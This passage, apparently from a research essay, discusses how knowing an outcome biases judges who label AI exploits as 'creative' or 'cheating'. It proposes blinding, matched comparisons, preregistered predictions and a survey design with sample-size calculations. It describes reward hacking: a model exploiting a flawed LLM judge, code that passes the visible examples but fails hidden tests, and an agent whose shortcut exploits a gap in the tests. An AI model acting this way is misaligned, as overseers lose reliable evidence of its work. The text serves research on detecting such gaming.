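This suggests that writing down the intended outcome matters more than listing every forbidden route. A judge who knows the purpose can recognize a violation that nobody predicted. Some cases will still be unclear, and giving these a separate label such as "not covered" would be better than forcing them into an existing one. People who know the task but not the result can then decide whether the rule should cover such cases in future.

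### Hiding the result

Withholding the result from judges keeps it from swaying them. Jain's audit for Cursor took a similar approach, having the AI auditor label runs without being told whether they had passed. But no second auditor labeled the same runs with that information, so the audit doesn't show how much withholding it changed the labels.

Hiding the result can throw away evidence, such as a complaint about code that nobody has read. One way to avoid this is to label each case twice. The judge first reads the record without the result and writes down a label. She then learns the result and may change the label, but only if she can name something it revealed about how the AI's solution works. She could change it because the program failed on negative numbers and a second look showed that it ignores the sign, but not because the customer lost money. Comparing the two labels also shows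 how often the result changed her mind, and in which direction.

The judge should recheck welcome results as often as unwelcome ones. Suppose a team has 100 runs that pleased everyone and 100 that didn't, with 20 shortcuts in each group. If the team investigates only the disappointing runs, it will find 20 shortcuts, all with bad results. It may then conclude that shortcuts usually end badly, even though every label it applied was correct.

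Some exploits show only in the result, as Schoenauer's absurd rock layouts did, but a judge can see what a system produced without learning whether anyone liked it. She can also see the results of checks that the researchers chose beforehand. In another of *SimHack*'s environments, a program counts as a hack if it passes every example in the prompt but none of the additional hidden tests. A program that passes some of the hidden tests is labeled "other", since it may be an honest attempt that misses unusual cases. This rule applies to every program and uses the result as evidence about the method.

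The judge should not see details that depend on luck or taste, such as whether a customer happened to enter a negative number, whether the video was funny, or whether another laboratory turned out to want upturned bricks.

### Comparing matched cases

Judges who already know the result can compare the case with an imagined version that ended differently. Kneer and Skoczen's participants mostly rated two equally careless farmers as equally negligent when they saw both, despite the different outcomes, so the same comparison might help with AI systems. A reviewer who has called a shortcut ingenious could reread the record and imagine that the shortcut caused damage. If she would now call it cheating, she should have to point to a difference in what the system did.

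Applying this to AI records is an extrapolation, and a reviewer who sees both endings may give matching labels just to look consistent.

An LLM judge doesn't have that problem, because a fresh copy doesn't remember the other ending. Suppose an auditor takes 100 records and shows each one to two copies of the judge, with a welcome ending for one copy and an unwelcome ending for the other. The copies disagree about 14 records. In 12 of these, only the copy that saw the unwelcome ending says "cheating", and in the other two, only the copy that saw the welcome one does. (These numbers are invented.) The unwelcome ending has raised the rate of "cheating" by

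(12 − 2) / 100 = 10 percentage points.

If the ending made no difference, the disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. An auditor could run this check before using a judge to count exploits, and remove the endings from the records if she found an effect.

### Recording predictions

People who think an exploit was obvious should be able to show that somebody predicted it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a way to record such predictions for language models. The researchers trained a model whose only reward came from an LLM judge with several kinds of weakness. Before training, they committed to a prediction of which kind the model would exploit first and a 90% confidence interval for the training step at which the exploitation would begin.

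They also defined beforehand what would count as exploiting a loophole. Every ten steps of training, the model answered 100 problems twice. They counted a kind of loophole as exploited if the share of answers that were wrong, used the loophole and fooled the judge was at least five percentage points (10 of the 200 answers) higher than at the start, at two checks in a row. A definition this exact prevents anyone from deciding afterward that a vague prediction came true.

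Those predictions used measurements of how the model behaved before training. To check whether designers should have foreseen an exploit, researchers would also need predictions from people. They could give 20 engineers the specification for the Lego task, without telling them what happened, and ask them to list likely exploits and estimate the probability of each. If 18 of them mention turning the brick over, it is fair to call the designers careless. If only one does, anyone who calls the exploit obvious is probably influenced by hindsight.

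An engineer could try to look wise by listing everything she can think of. A scoring rule can discourage this. For each exploit on her list, the penalty is

(p − x)²,

where p is her stated probability and x is 1 if the exploit happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose she lists 40 exploits and one happens. If she gave each of them 70%, her total penalty is 39 × 0.49 + 0.09 = 19.2. If she gave each 2.5%, it is about 0.98. She does much better with the low figures, but then she is on record as having thought the exploit unlikely.

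Someone still has to decide whether a prediction matches what happened. "The arm will get the grasping reward without grasping" is much easier to predict than "the arm will flip the brick", and the first prediction may be reason enough to check the reward again. The person who compares the predictions with the exploit shouldn't know who made them.

### An experiment on the label itself

These procedures would be easier to justify if researchers knew how strongly results affect the choice between "creative" and "cheating". An experiment to measure this would show every participant the same transcript with one of two endings, chosen at random.

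For example, a company asks an AI agent to make its daily sales report run faster without changing the totals. The agent notices that the program looks up an exchange rate for every sale, and changes it to use one rate for the whole day. The company's tests use data from a day when rates barely moved, so the new program passes. Participants see every step the agent took. They also learn that on about one day in 50, rates move enough to make the report wrong.

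In one ending, rates stay steady on the first day and the manager is delighted to get the report in seconds. In the other, a currency falls sharply that afternoon, the total is wrong by $40,000 and the manager is furious. In both, the agent did the same thing and its program falls short of what the company wanted, because it can't be relied on to give the right totals. Stating the odds makes participants less likely to learn about the risk from the ending, as the expert's figure did in the flood story.

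Participants then choose whether "creative" or "cheating" better describes what the agent did. Because some people would say both or neither, participants should next rate each word separately from 1 to 7. They should also answer whether the solution relied on a gap in the tests and how likely the report was to be wrong, so that researchers can check whether a change in label reflects a change in beliefs about the facts.

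The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs about

n = 7.849 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who choose "cheating" after the unwelcome and welcome endings. The number 7.849 is (1.960 + 0.842)², with the first figure coming from the 5% threshold and the second from the 80% chance.

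| "Cheating" after each ending | Difference | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 95 | 190 |
| 55% and 45% | 10 points | 389 | 778 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 5 points | 1,566 | 3,132 |

Ten points seems a sensible target. Lima and colleagues found that a patient's death raised blame for a medical AI by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. If people say "cheating" whenever their disapproval passes some threshold, and about half of them pass it, effects of that size would change the share who say "cheating" by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Researchers also need to recruit more people than they intend to analyze. Kneer and Skoczen excluded 69 of the 238 people they recruited for their expert experiment, mostly for failing basic checks or finishing too fast. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 1,100 people to analyze 778.

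A pilot test should confirm that people disagree about how to label the transcript. If 95% of them call the agent's shortcut cheating however the transcript ends, the ending can change few labels. For the same reason, a large effect in this one transcript wouldn't show that results strongly influence labels for clear cases. To test that, researchers would need several transcripts, including some in which the AI plainly breaks a rule and some in which it plainly doesn't, with enough participants for each.
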